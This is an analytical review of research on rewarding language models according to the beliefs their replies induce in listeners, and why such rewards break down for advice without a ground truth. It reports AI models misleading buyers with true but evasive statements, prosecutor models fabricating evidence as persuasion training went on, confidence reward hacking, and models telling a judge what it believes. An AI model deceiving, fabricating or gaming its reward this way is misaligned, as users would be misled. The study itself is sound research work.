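# Rewarding AI models for the beliefs they induce when the truth cannot be checked

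## How a reward for the listener's beliefs works

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. A person or a program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use this method to make their models helpful and safe, and some researchers have also tried to use it to make models honest. One way to do that is to score how an answer changes the reader's beliefs. The model loses reward if its answer moves those beliefs further from the truth, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

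In such a scheme, the speaker is the model whose words are scored. The listener is the person those words address or, in most of the experiments, another language model playing that person. The induced belief is what the listener believes after reading, and the reward depends on how it compares with the ground truth, which is the true answer or the true state of the world. Games with hidden information and quizzes with answer keys have a ground truth. Such rewards are hard to extend to ordinary conversation because there is no ground truth for advice about whether to change careers or how to care for a sick parent.

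This work often uses a few training methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method in its title, RLHF, into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *StatLLaMA* (2026), the most common algorithm for the last step is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much a single update can change the model. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a lighter variant that instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses no reward model and learns from pairs of answers of which people preferred one, as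 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities drift away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

### True statements that mislead

A reward for honesty that checks each statement and deducts points for the false ones does not penalize a speaker who misleads without lying. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample dialogue in which a customer wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen. The laptop on offer has none of these features. When the customer asks about the display, the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". When the customer wonders aloud whether that means a touchscreen, the agent talks about a streamlined interface and a fluid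 workflow. The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all three features. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, found no deceptive statement in the exchange.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, calls this "pragmatic distortion" and lists it beside fabrication and omission. The rubric in *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, also covers misleading omissions and implicature. It leaves out whether the system meant to mislead, on the grounds that a transcript does not reveal intent. A listener-based reward instead needs a guess at what a reader would take away, which can be made from the transcript.

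The case for looking at the listener goes back to *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), which gives four reasons why the truth of individual statements is the wrong thing to measure. Nobody can tell the entire truth, so some omission is unavoidable. True statements can leave a false impression. A false statement can bring a listener closer to the truth. For example, if a buyer expects a four-bedroom house to have one bedroom and the seller says it has five, the buyer ends up better informed. And a less accurate statement can lead someone to act more in line with their own goals. The last two reasons are harder to accept as claims about deception than the first two, since many people would say the seller lied regardless of the effect on the buyer's beliefs.

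### The regret definition

The 2024 paper builds its definition around a seller, Sam, and a buyer, Luca, who must decide whether to go to a house showing. Formally this is a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps without seeing everything. Sam knows the true state of the house, $s$, and sends a message. Luca updates his beliefs using his own idea of how truthful Sam is, which may be mistaken, and then takes the action that looks best to him. The definition compares how Luca fares with how he would have fared had he acted on his prior beliefs and never spoken to Sam:

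$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_L\sim\pi_L(b_L^0)}\left[r_L(s,a_L)\right]-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a_L\sim\pi_L(b_L^t)}\left[r_L(s,a_L)\right]$$

Here $b_L^0$ stands for Luca's beliefs before the conversation and $b_L^t$ for his beliefs at step $t$, $\pi_L$ is the rule by which he picks an action $a_L$ from his beliefs, and $r_L$ is his reward. Positive regret means that Sam was deceptive, negative regret that Sam was altruistic, and zero that Sam was neutral. (The equation as printed in the paper has the two sums the other way round, which would make every helpful speaker a deceiver. The order above follows the authors' verbal definition.)

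Suppose that visiting a suitable house is worth 1 to Luca, visiting an unsuitable one is worth −1, and staying home is worth 0. Given his prior beliefs, he would have stayed home. If Sam steers the conversation away from the missing garage and Luca goes, the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. If Luca would have gone anyway, Sam's evasions don't change what Luca does, so the regret is 0 however false Luca's beliefs about the house become.

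The paper handles that awkward second case by letting $r_L$ be whatever the listener cares about. It can be the task reward, as in the example, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, in which case regret measures how much less accurate those beliefs have become. Later belief-based rewards are a special case of this reward.

To test which version matches ordinary judgments of deception, 50 people rated interactions for deceptiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions from each of three situations (the house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between two colleagues), for a total of 1,500 ratings. The formal model chose what the speaker conveyed, and a language model put it into natural English. The human ratings were then correlated with regret in task reward, regret in beliefs, and a combination of the two with weights learned by regression.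 Language models also rated the interactions directly, and GPT-4's ratings came closest to the human ones.

| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Beliefs predicted the ratings better than outcomes did in all three situations. In the house sale, beliefs alone did almost as well as beliefs and outcomes combined, with a difference of only 0.03. Even that overstates the gain a little, because a regression on two quantities always fits the ratings it learned from at least as well as a regression on either one alone, and the paper reports no test on fresh ratings. The nutrition correlation of 0.37 is weak, accounting for about 14 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in how the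 listener interprets what the speaker says. It leaves open whether a speaker has deceived a listener whose beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter to the listener's decision.

### Belief misalignment

In 2025 a partly different team, again led by Marwa Abdulhai of UC Berkeley, kept the part of this idea about beliefs and applied it to free conversation between language models. The method starts with a feature vector $\phi$, a list in which each entry is 1 if a statement about the world is true and 0 if it is false. For the house sale, the five entries record whether the house is big and whether it has a garage, a quiet neighborhood, a basement and a backyard. The speaker knows all five and on each turn can state a feature correctly, state it falsely or leave it out.

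The theory behind the metric assumes a naive listener, who takes any stated feature to be correct with probability $1-\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$. If the listener gives a garage a probability $p$ and the speaker says there is one, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,p}{(1-\epsilon)\,p+\epsilon\,(1-p)}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a listener whose belief is at 0.5 moves to 0.9. The listener never grows suspicious, whatever the speaker stands to gain. This deliberate simplification affects the score, because the same lie would shift a wary listener's belief less and so count as less deceptive.

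Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's distance from the truth over the whole conversation, per speaker turn:

$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{1}{n_D}\left(\lVert\phi-b_L^{n_D}\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_L^{0}\rVert_1\right)$$

Here $n_D$ is the number of speaker turns, and the two $b_L$ terms are the listener's beliefs after the last turn and before the first. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across features. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. During training, the reward includes the score as a penalty.

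In an example with three features, a garage, a quiet neighborhood and a basement, the true values are (1, 0, 1). The buyer knows nothing at first and gives each feature a probability of 0.5, so the distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The seller truthfully says on the first turn that there is a garage, then falsely says on the second that the neighborhood is quiet. The seller never mentions the basement. The buyer's beliefs are now (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), and the distance is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.4. The score is (1.4 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.05. By this measure the seller was slightly more helpful than if they had said nothing, because the true statement about the garage reduced the distance by 0.4 and the lie about the neighborhood increased it by only 0.3.

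The formula also gives every feature the same weight, even if the buyer is a light sleeper who takes the bus, for whom only the feature the speaker lied about matters. The 2024 definition could account for that through the task reward, but belief misalignment cannot. Because the formula divides by the number of turns, a speaker can also reduce the penalty by padding the conversation. Creating one false belief scores 0.5 in a two-turn conversation and 0.1 in a ten-turn one.

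The reward depends on an estimate of what the listener believes, which Abdulhai and colleagues get from a language model instead of the naive listener. They give the model the dialogue so far and ask for its best guess about the listener's belief in each feature, as a single integer. In the paper's examples the guesses are all 0 or 1, so the distance is the number of features the listener has wrong. Using a language model lets the metric detect the laptop salesman's deception. He never states that the machine has a touchscreen, so a listener who updated only on stated features would have learned nothing false from him, but a language model can infer from the conversation what a customer would conclude. The metric's advantage over checking statements one at a time therefore depends on how well the model infers the listener's beliefs.

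One of the paper's own examples suggests that the method does not always read the listener's beliefs correctly. A charity worker promotes a planned community kitchen in Kenya to a donor and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Belief misalignment is 0.25, and the paper credits the measure with catching the omission. But in the paper's record of the donor's beliefs, the donor already thought before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children and had a full team of staff. Both false beliefs remained at the end, so they cancel out of the before-and-after difference. The positive score comes from two other features. According to the record, the donor stopped believing in the kitchen, despite hearing about it in nearly every message, and came to believe that the charity was new and had high administrative costs, when the worker had said only that it was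 in its early stages. Some of this must be noise in the reading of beliefs, but the cancellation follows from the formula, so a speaker who notices a false belief and leaves it uncorrected is not penalized for it.

### How well the measure matches human judgment

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the metric on four tasks. The house sale and the nutrition consultation came from the earlier paper. In the third task, a charity worker asks for a donation, and in the fourth, Deal or No Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. Eight models played the speaker, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and four versions of Llama 3.1. All eight are now several generations old.

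For the comparison with human judgment, 20 annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 per task, from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788. Counting the utterances that an LLM judge calls deceptive gave 0.672, counting false statements gave 0.609, and asking the judge for a deceptiveness rating gave 0.584. The nearest competitor, at 0.738, was a measure called deceptive regret, which adds up how much the listener's beliefs move on each turn and ignores whether they move toward the truth or away from it. (Despite the name, this is not the regret of the 2024 paper, which measures lost reward.)

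The measured benefit of including the truth is a small rise in correlation with human ratings, from 0.738 for deceptive regret to 0.788 for belief misalignment. With 60 dialogues, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, which contains the figure for deceptive regret and, just barely, the figure for a simple count of deceptive utterances. The logical case for including the truth is stronger than the statistical one. In another example from the appendix, a seller describes a house accurately and the buyer's errors fall from two to none. The seller scores high on deceptive regret because the buyer's beliefs moved a lot, while belief misalignment is strongly negative, as it should be. A measure that does not account for the direction of belief change can match human ratings only if speakers who change minds mostly change them for the worse, which may be common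 enough in sales dialogues.

It is also unclear from the paper and its appendix whether the human annotators saw the true facts of each scenario, as the LLM judges did. If they did, they could compare the listener's impressions with reality, as the metric does, so a high correlation is unsurprising. If they did not, they were judging tone, evasiveness and plausibility, and the correlation means that the metric tracks how deceptive a conversation feels to someone who cannot check it. Both results would be interesting, but only the first bears on whether the metric identifies people who were actually misled.

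The paper's abstract reports deceptive behavior in about 26 percent of dialogue turns. That figure matches the judge's count of deceptive utterances, averaged over the four tasks (0.263), so it appears to come from one of the older metrics. Average belief misalignment is 0.43, on a scale normalized to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the housing task generally run from about −1 to 0.5, and the paper does not give the conversion. If the conversion is linear, a speaker who leaves the listener exactly as well informed as before scores about 0.67, and a model that scores 0.49 brings buyers closer to the truth on average. The normalized scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not rates of deception.

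Compared that way, the models differ considerably, and the usual safety training does not reliably help. In the nutrition task, the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.13, against 0.44 for the base model. In the housing task, where the seller wants something from the buyer, instruction tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.20 to 0.67. The paper interprets this as a sign that more capable models use deception when it benefits them. Telling models to be truthful was also unreliable. In the same task, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score but raised that of the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama.

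### Training on the metric

The authors then trained a small Llama model to play the seller. They first fine-tuned it on about 9,700 pieces of dialogue from the housing task and then used PPO, with a KL penalty, to push belief misalignment down. In other runs they rewarded task success, or both together, and they tried other training methods. They tested on about 2,400 held-out examples. A selection of the results:

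| Seller in the housing task | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama, 8B | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, the 77.6 percent reduction reported in the abstract. Task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The paper describes this as no significant sacrifice, which understates a loss of about a quarter. Some loss is to be expected, because the scenarios are designed so that the house never fully matches what the buyer wants, and a seller who admits this will get fewer visits. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, without any reinforcement learning, achieved well over half of the reduction with almost no loss of task reward.

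So a model can learn from this reward, at least in one task with five known facts, but it is less certain that the model learned to be honest. A language model's guesses about what the buyer believes supplied the reward and were also used to measure the improvement, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained seller. A seller that had found ways to produce good guesses from that particular model would have the same results in the table.

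Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a reward that depended on a listener's beliefs but not on the truth. They used GRPO to train small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a larger model playing a juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model's average shift in that probability rose from 0.49 to 0.86 in 100 training steps. Over the same steps, its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

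The reward did not require dishonesty or coercion. Wei and colleagues found that the tactics associated with the largest shifts in belief included honest ones, such as logical argument, as well as fabrication, misrepresentation and browbeating. But a reward based only on belief change doesn't distinguish a sound argument from an invented witness, so training reinforced whatever worked. The models also fabricated far more than before in the house sale and the nutrition consultation, where they had received no training. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic that an LLM judge spotted cut the number of such tactics by about 55 percent, but made the models somewhat less persuasive. The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortion.

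The trained models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications. When shown the same set of fabricated claims, later versions accepted more of them as true than earlier versions did, and they accepted even more when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor. Part of what looks like lying in these games may therefore be confusion. The experimenters could still tell fabrications from evidence because every case came with a fixed list of evidence, which is why they chose the Old Bailey trials.

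## Where the true state enters the reward, and what advice lacks

The Old Bailey trials needed only a list of evidence, but to measure belief misalignment, someone has to decide which facts a scenario contains before any dialogue runs. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the nutrition consultation and the charity appeal five facts each, like the house sale, and kept the number small partly so that human raters could cope. The prompts for the speaker and the LLM judges contain the true values. The question about the listener's beliefs covers only these facts, so each belief can be subtracted from a true value.

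Each of these steps removes a decision that the grader would have to make in an ordinary conversation. If the seller convinces the buyer that the local school is excellent, the score doesn't change, because schools aren't on the list. The grader doesn't have to decide whether the school matters to this buyer, or how good a school must be to count as excellent. A real buyer forms dozens of impressions that nobody listed beforehand.

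### Nutrition advice with stipulated facts

The scenario determines what is true even in the nutrition consultation, though people do ask chatbots how to have more energy. In the standard version, protein, exercise and hydration boost energy, while herbal tea and cutting out all carbohydrates do not, a list that a dietitian might more or less accept. In one of the sample dialogues in the appendix, cutting out all carbohydrates does boost energy, because the scenario for that run sets its entry to 1.

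The nutritionist in that dialogue tells the patient that omitting carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy, that it may help in the long run, and that many people do better on a balanced diet. Outside the game this would pass for cautious advice. Abdulhai and colleagues call the nutritionist "moderately deceptive", and the dialogue scores 0.33, because the patient ends up doubting a method that works in the scenario. (The blame may be misplaced even within the game. According to the record of the patient's beliefs, the patient gave up on the carbohydrate method after the nutritionist's first message, which was about protein.)

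This is reasonable for an experiment on deception, since a game with hidden information needs some state to hide. But a model trained on such a reward learns to be faithful to a scenario sheet. No such sheet exists for a real patient who asks about carbohydrates, and the answer depends on their health, what they would eat instead, and research that nutritionists still argue about.

### A reply about leaving a job

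Career advice is further still from the house sale. Suppose a user earns $95,000 a year at an insurance company and has an offer of $70,000 plus stock options from a start-up with twelve employees. The user has $32,000 in savings, spends $4,000 a month, and asks a chatbot whether to go. The chatbot replies:

> The start-up would pay you $25,000 less a year, and your savings would cover about eight months of expenses. It closed a funding round in the spring and will probably still be in business in two years. If you stay where you are, you'll be doing the same work five years from now. You'd learn far more at the start-up, and at this point in your career that's worth more than the money. I'd take the offer.

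To score this reply the way Abdulhai and colleagues score a house seller, a grader would have to turn it into a list of claims and mark each one 0 or 1.

| Claim | Kind | What the grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| The pay is $25,000 lower, and savings would last eight months | Checkable now | The user's figures |
| The company closed a funding round in the spring | Checkable now | A filing or a news report |
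| It will probably still be in business in two years | Checkable later | Two years |
| If you stay, you'll be doing the same work in five years | Counterfactual, if the user leaves | A career the user won't have |
| You'd learn far more at the start-up | Counterfactual either way | Both careers, side by side |
| Learning is worth more than the money, so take the offer | Evaluative | A view of what is good for this user |
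| Options usually vest over several years, and people who leave early lose most of them | Omitted | A decision about what the reply should have covered |

The claims a grader can check today matter least, because the user already knows the salaries and can do the subtraction. The decision depends on the middle and lower rows, where the grader has little or nothing to enter.

Waiting solves part of the problem with the forecast, but by the time the two years are up, the developer will have replaced the model several times. One outcome also can't settle whether a claim that something will "probably" happen was a good one, because a start-up with a 70 percent chance of survival still fails 30 percent of the time.

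The omission poses a different problem. The grader can check the offer letter to see how the stock options vest, but can't look up whether the reply should have mentioned the vesting terms. Any reply leaves out thousands of true things, and in the house game the list of five features determines in advance which of them count.

### Facts out of reach and questions without a fact

Some of the questions the grader can't answer still have correct answers. A few executives know whether the insurance company has already decided to close the user's department. Whether the start-up survives until the end of 2028 will be known then. There is probably also a fact about whether the user would have won a promotion by staying, or at least a correct probability, although nobody will ever observe it. A speaker can be more or less accurate about all of these. A grader who guesses at them will sometimes be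 wrong, but would be wrong less often with more time, money or access.

"Learning is worth more than the money" may not be like that. If it means that this user, on reflection, would care more about learning, there may be a fact that the grader can't reach. If it means that anyone in the user's position ought to care more about learning, there may be no fact at all. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether claims of that sort can be true. If they can't, a grader who writes 1 in that row is choosing a value for the model to promote, not making a guess that could turn out wrong. That may be a good thing for a developer to do, but it doesn't keep false beliefs out of the user's head.

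A model can still mislead people when a question has no factual answer. If it thinks a user should stay but recommends leaving because the user seems keen to leave, it has been dishonest about its assessment, whether or not a correct answer exists.

### Distance from the truth rewards overconfidence

Even with a complete answer key, belief misalignment would give bad incentives to an adviser who is unsure. This problem doesn't arise in the house sale because the seller knows every feature for certain.

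Suppose that the speaker gives the start-up a 0.7 chance of surviving two years, and that the listener ends the conversation with probability $q$. If the company survives, the listener's distance from the truth is $1-q$. If it fails, the distance is $q$. By the speaker's own lights, the expected distance is therefore

$$0.7\,(1-q)+0.3\,q=0.7-0.4\,q$$

This falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the speaker does best when the listener is certain. (The listener's starting distance also enters the metric, but nothing the speaker says can change it.) Squaring the distances gives a different result:

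$$0.7\,(1-q)^2+0.3\,q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

The lowest value is now at $q=0.7$, where the listener believes exactly what the speaker believes.

| Listener's final probability | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, calls a score proper if forecasters get their best score by predicting what they truly believe, and strictly proper if that is the only way to get it. "Best" means best on average, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define it in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The squared distance, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper, but the absolute distance is not proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that with absolute distance the best report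 is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the forecaster's real probability is below or above one half. In a belief-based reward, the listener's final belief takes the place of the forecaster's report, and the speaker influences it with words.

Squaring fixes the formula only if the belief readings are probabilities. It changes nothing with the whole-number guesses that Abdulhai and colleagues collect. If each guess rounds the listener's belief to 0 or 1, the score is a count of errors with or without squaring. Brehmer and Gneiting class error counts as proper but not strictly proper. Under such a count, a speaker whose own belief is 0.7 gets the same score whether the listener ends up at 0.7 or certain, so training doesn't reward the speaker for keeping the words "but it could well fail".

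Reward proposals keep using the absolute distance. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) review training rewards for the confidence that models state in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They point out that one recent proposal uses the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and is not proper.

### Linguistic calibration

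A reward that uses a proper score for the reader's beliefs was proposed before belief misalignment. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) started from a speaker that is often unsure, such as a model writing a clinical note without knowing the diagnosis. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. For example, about 40 percent of the answers to which readers give a 40 percent chance turn out to be right.

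The training data came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. For each question, one language model wrote a request for a paragraph on the topic, and the model in training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrote the paragraph. A reader then saw the paragraph and the question, and assigned probabilities to the possible answers using only the information in the paragraph. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, which is another strictly proper score. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the reward is about −0.5. If the paragraph confidently supports a wrong answer and the reader gives the correct one a probability of only 0.05, the reward is about −3.

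A model that never expresses doubt can't learn through trial and error that expressing doubt earns reward, so Band and colleagues first taught it to. They sampled many paragraphs for the same request, had another model summarize how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned on the summaries. The summaries stated a claim with 90 percent confidence if it appeared in nine of ten samples. They then ran reinforcement learning with PPO, using small trained networks in place of the reader and a KL penalty to stop the model from exploiting those networks' mistakes.

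Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than after training for factual accuracy alone, and at least as accurate. Band and colleagues found this with both human and simulated readers. The improvement also carried over to science and biomedical questions and to short biographies of 500 people, although the model had trained only on trivia.

The biographies show that this design leaves subjective claims unscored. Band and colleagues had a language model split each biography into claims and discard the subjective ones, then checked the rest against Wikipedia. In one sample biography, of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model hedges its facts with percentages and then writes, "I am certain that Rory Byrne has had a profound impact" on Formula One. A filter for subjective claims would most likely drop that sentence, so the model would not be penalized for its certainty. The same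 filter would remove the recommendation from the reply about the start-up. Band and colleagues considered rewarding the model for how people's real decisions turned out, which would have covered advice, but decided that such rewards are too hard to obtain.

Much of the later work drops the reader and scores the confidence that the model itself states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* is the paper that later authors mostly build on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) the model gives an answer and a confidence, and receives 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If its chance of being right is $p$ and it reports $p$ honestly, its expected reward is

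$$p\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)+(1-p)\left(-p^2\right)=p^2$$

A better answer therefore always earns a higher expected reward. This can fail if a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. A model with an even chance of being right would then average about −0.19 for giving its best answer with honest confidence, but close to 0 for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking". They worked out which combinations of rewards prevent it and showed that it happens on practical datasets with combinations that don't. So a proper score guarantees honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but not that the model gives its best answer.

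Other researchers have extended the idea to longer texts. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence that models state in long-form answers, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates such answers claim by claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a finished answer with hedging phrases that match a calibrated estimate of its confidence. For factual long-form answers, researchers can replace the answer key with documents. One baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) rewards a model according to whether retrieved text supports what it wrote. But all these methods need something to check against. Tan and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

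### Why scoring the text alone cannot work

A reward $R(x,y)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ cannot be enough to make models honest, even if it checks that the reply hedges, gives reasons and mentions the other side. Suppose two models receive the same prompt, and one believes the start-up has a 0.7 chance of survival while the other believes the chance is 0.2. Any text that maximizes $R$ for one model also maximizes it for the other, but their honest replies differ. So the reward either gives at least one model an incentive to say what it doesn't believe, or scores the two honest replies equally and gives neither model a reason to choose its own.

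Adding a simulated listener doesn't help, because the listener's beliefs come from the text. The house sale avoids this problem because the seller's prompt lists the facts, so anyone who reads it knows both what is true and what the seller believes. But a user who asks for advice about leaving a job can't include the answer in the prompt.

An answer key works because the right answer can differ between cases that look the same to the model. If seven in ten start-ups of this kind survive and the model can't distinguish the survivors, then under squared distance it does best on average by leaving the listener with a belief of 0.7 that a given start-up will survive. If it later learns to distinguish them, it has learned something true. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents, proves that maximizing a strictly proper score is the same as minimizing the sum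 of two gaps, one for information the agent failed to acquire and one for its failure to turn the information it has into an accurate forecast. A reward that uses the truth therefore trains knowledge and candor together, and even a perfectly honest model can lose points for ignorance.

So the reward for advice has to include something that varies with either the truth or what the model believes. This could be the outcome once it is known, a judge's opinion, the model's internal activations, its answers to other questions, or the answers of other respondents.

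### Outcomes

This is already routine for public events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper scores as training rewards. In theory they all favor the same forecast, but they can train a model differently when data are limited. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), warns that a reward for a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened. An event with a good forecast of 0.7 still fails to happen three times in ten, so the reward becomes informative only over many forecasts.

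A further problem with career advice is that it affects which outcomes anyone gets to see. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which models report how much each factor influenced their output and a verifier tests the reports by changing the factors. A Brier-type score for those reports is strictly proper if the choice of what to test doesn't depend on the report. If it does, a proper score is not enough to guarantee honesty.

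With advice, the dependence is hard to avoid. Suppose the speaker is 90 percent sure that the start-up will fail within two years, and thinks the user has an even chance of promotion at the insurance company. Under squared distance, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.09 for the start-up and 0.25 for the promotion. If the grader can score only the forecast about the job the user chooses, the speaker expects a lower penalty when the user leaves for the start-up, even though it will probably fail. The speaker can encourage this by telling the user that there is no chance of a promotion, a claim the grader can't check if the user leaves.

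A randomized trial compares groups of people, so it doesn't need to observe the career a person did not take. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most of the 2,302 participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed their careers, the figure was about 65 percent. The advice groups' well-being was no better than the control group's.

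This trial is about as close to a ground truth for advice as recent research comes, but it would make a poor training reward. It measures the average effect of talking to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether a particular person was right to take a particular job. Well-being after three weeks also seems a strange measure for a decision whose benefits may take years to appear, and an adviser might do well on it by keeping people comfortable through never mentioning unwelcome facts.

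### Rubrics, references and other opinions

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the advice was safe. Clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counselors wrote rubrics and graded sample replies, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on those grades. The model picked the right level of harm on a five-point scale 70 percent of the time, and it separated clearly safe replies from clearly harmful ones 96 percent of the time. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers concluded that 0.09 percent of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice. This is reassuring about harm but has little bearing on truth, since "take the offer" and "turn it down" could both pass as safe when one of them may be badly wrong for this user.

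Rubrics have also become a common training reward where no answer key exists. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a judge model a checklist for each prompt and train with GRPO on the resulting scores. On a set of questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, their best version improved by up to 28 percent over training on a judge's overall rating, and did at least as well as training with reference answers written by experts. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that a reward from an answer key is formally a rubric with one item, which checks whether the answer matches the known one. The change is larger than this suggests, because without known answers each item records what its author thinks a good reply contains.

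A rubric for the start-up question might require the model to ask how long the savings would last, explain how the options vest, and avoid promising that the company will succeed. The vesting item has the advantage of catching the omission, which checking the reply's own claims could not do. But a model can satisfy all three items regardless of its assessment of the start-up, and a reply that recommends leaving can score as high as one that recommends staying. If the rubric's author added an item that settles the matter, such as "advises against leaving", the reward would teach the model to repeat the author's view.

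*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) takes these opinions from subject-matter experts. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a method that extracts the criteria for each question from web pages, and reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with answer keys for closed ones worked better than using either alone. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a complete reference answer to compare replies with. References from frontier models made weaker judges considerably more accurate, and references written by people improved even strong judges. "Accurate" here can only mean closer to some other verdict on which reply is better. If the reference advises the user to take the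 job, the judge will tend to favor replies that do the same.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) even describes the result as verifiable. The method shows the model pairs of replies from preference datasets and rewards it for picking the one the dataset marks as preferred. Training on about 20,000 such pairs improved a 14-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks by 3.29 points over ordinary RLHF, so the method may well be useful. But the check verifies only that the model agrees with the label. If raters preferred the encouraging reply about the start-up to the discouraging one, the model is rewarded for picking the encouraging reply, whether or not it is accurate.

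Recent evaluations of personal advice also rely on opinion, though they differ in whose opinion they use. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and on effectiveness and warmth. The paper also reports that GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how adapting to individual users affects models, describes a benchmark that compares models with crowdsourced human advice and finds the models more sycophantic. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked the recipients themselves, who had to decide about a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic,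 but their donations were no different.

Training on the recipients' ratings in that experiment would produce a model that people trust more, without evidence that it deserves more trust. Expert judges are better, at least on questions where experts know the answer. But for any fixed judge, expert or not, the highest-scoring reply to a given prompt is the one that agrees with the judge. A model that can tell what its judge believes will therefore score higher by saying that than by saying what it believes itself, when the two differ.

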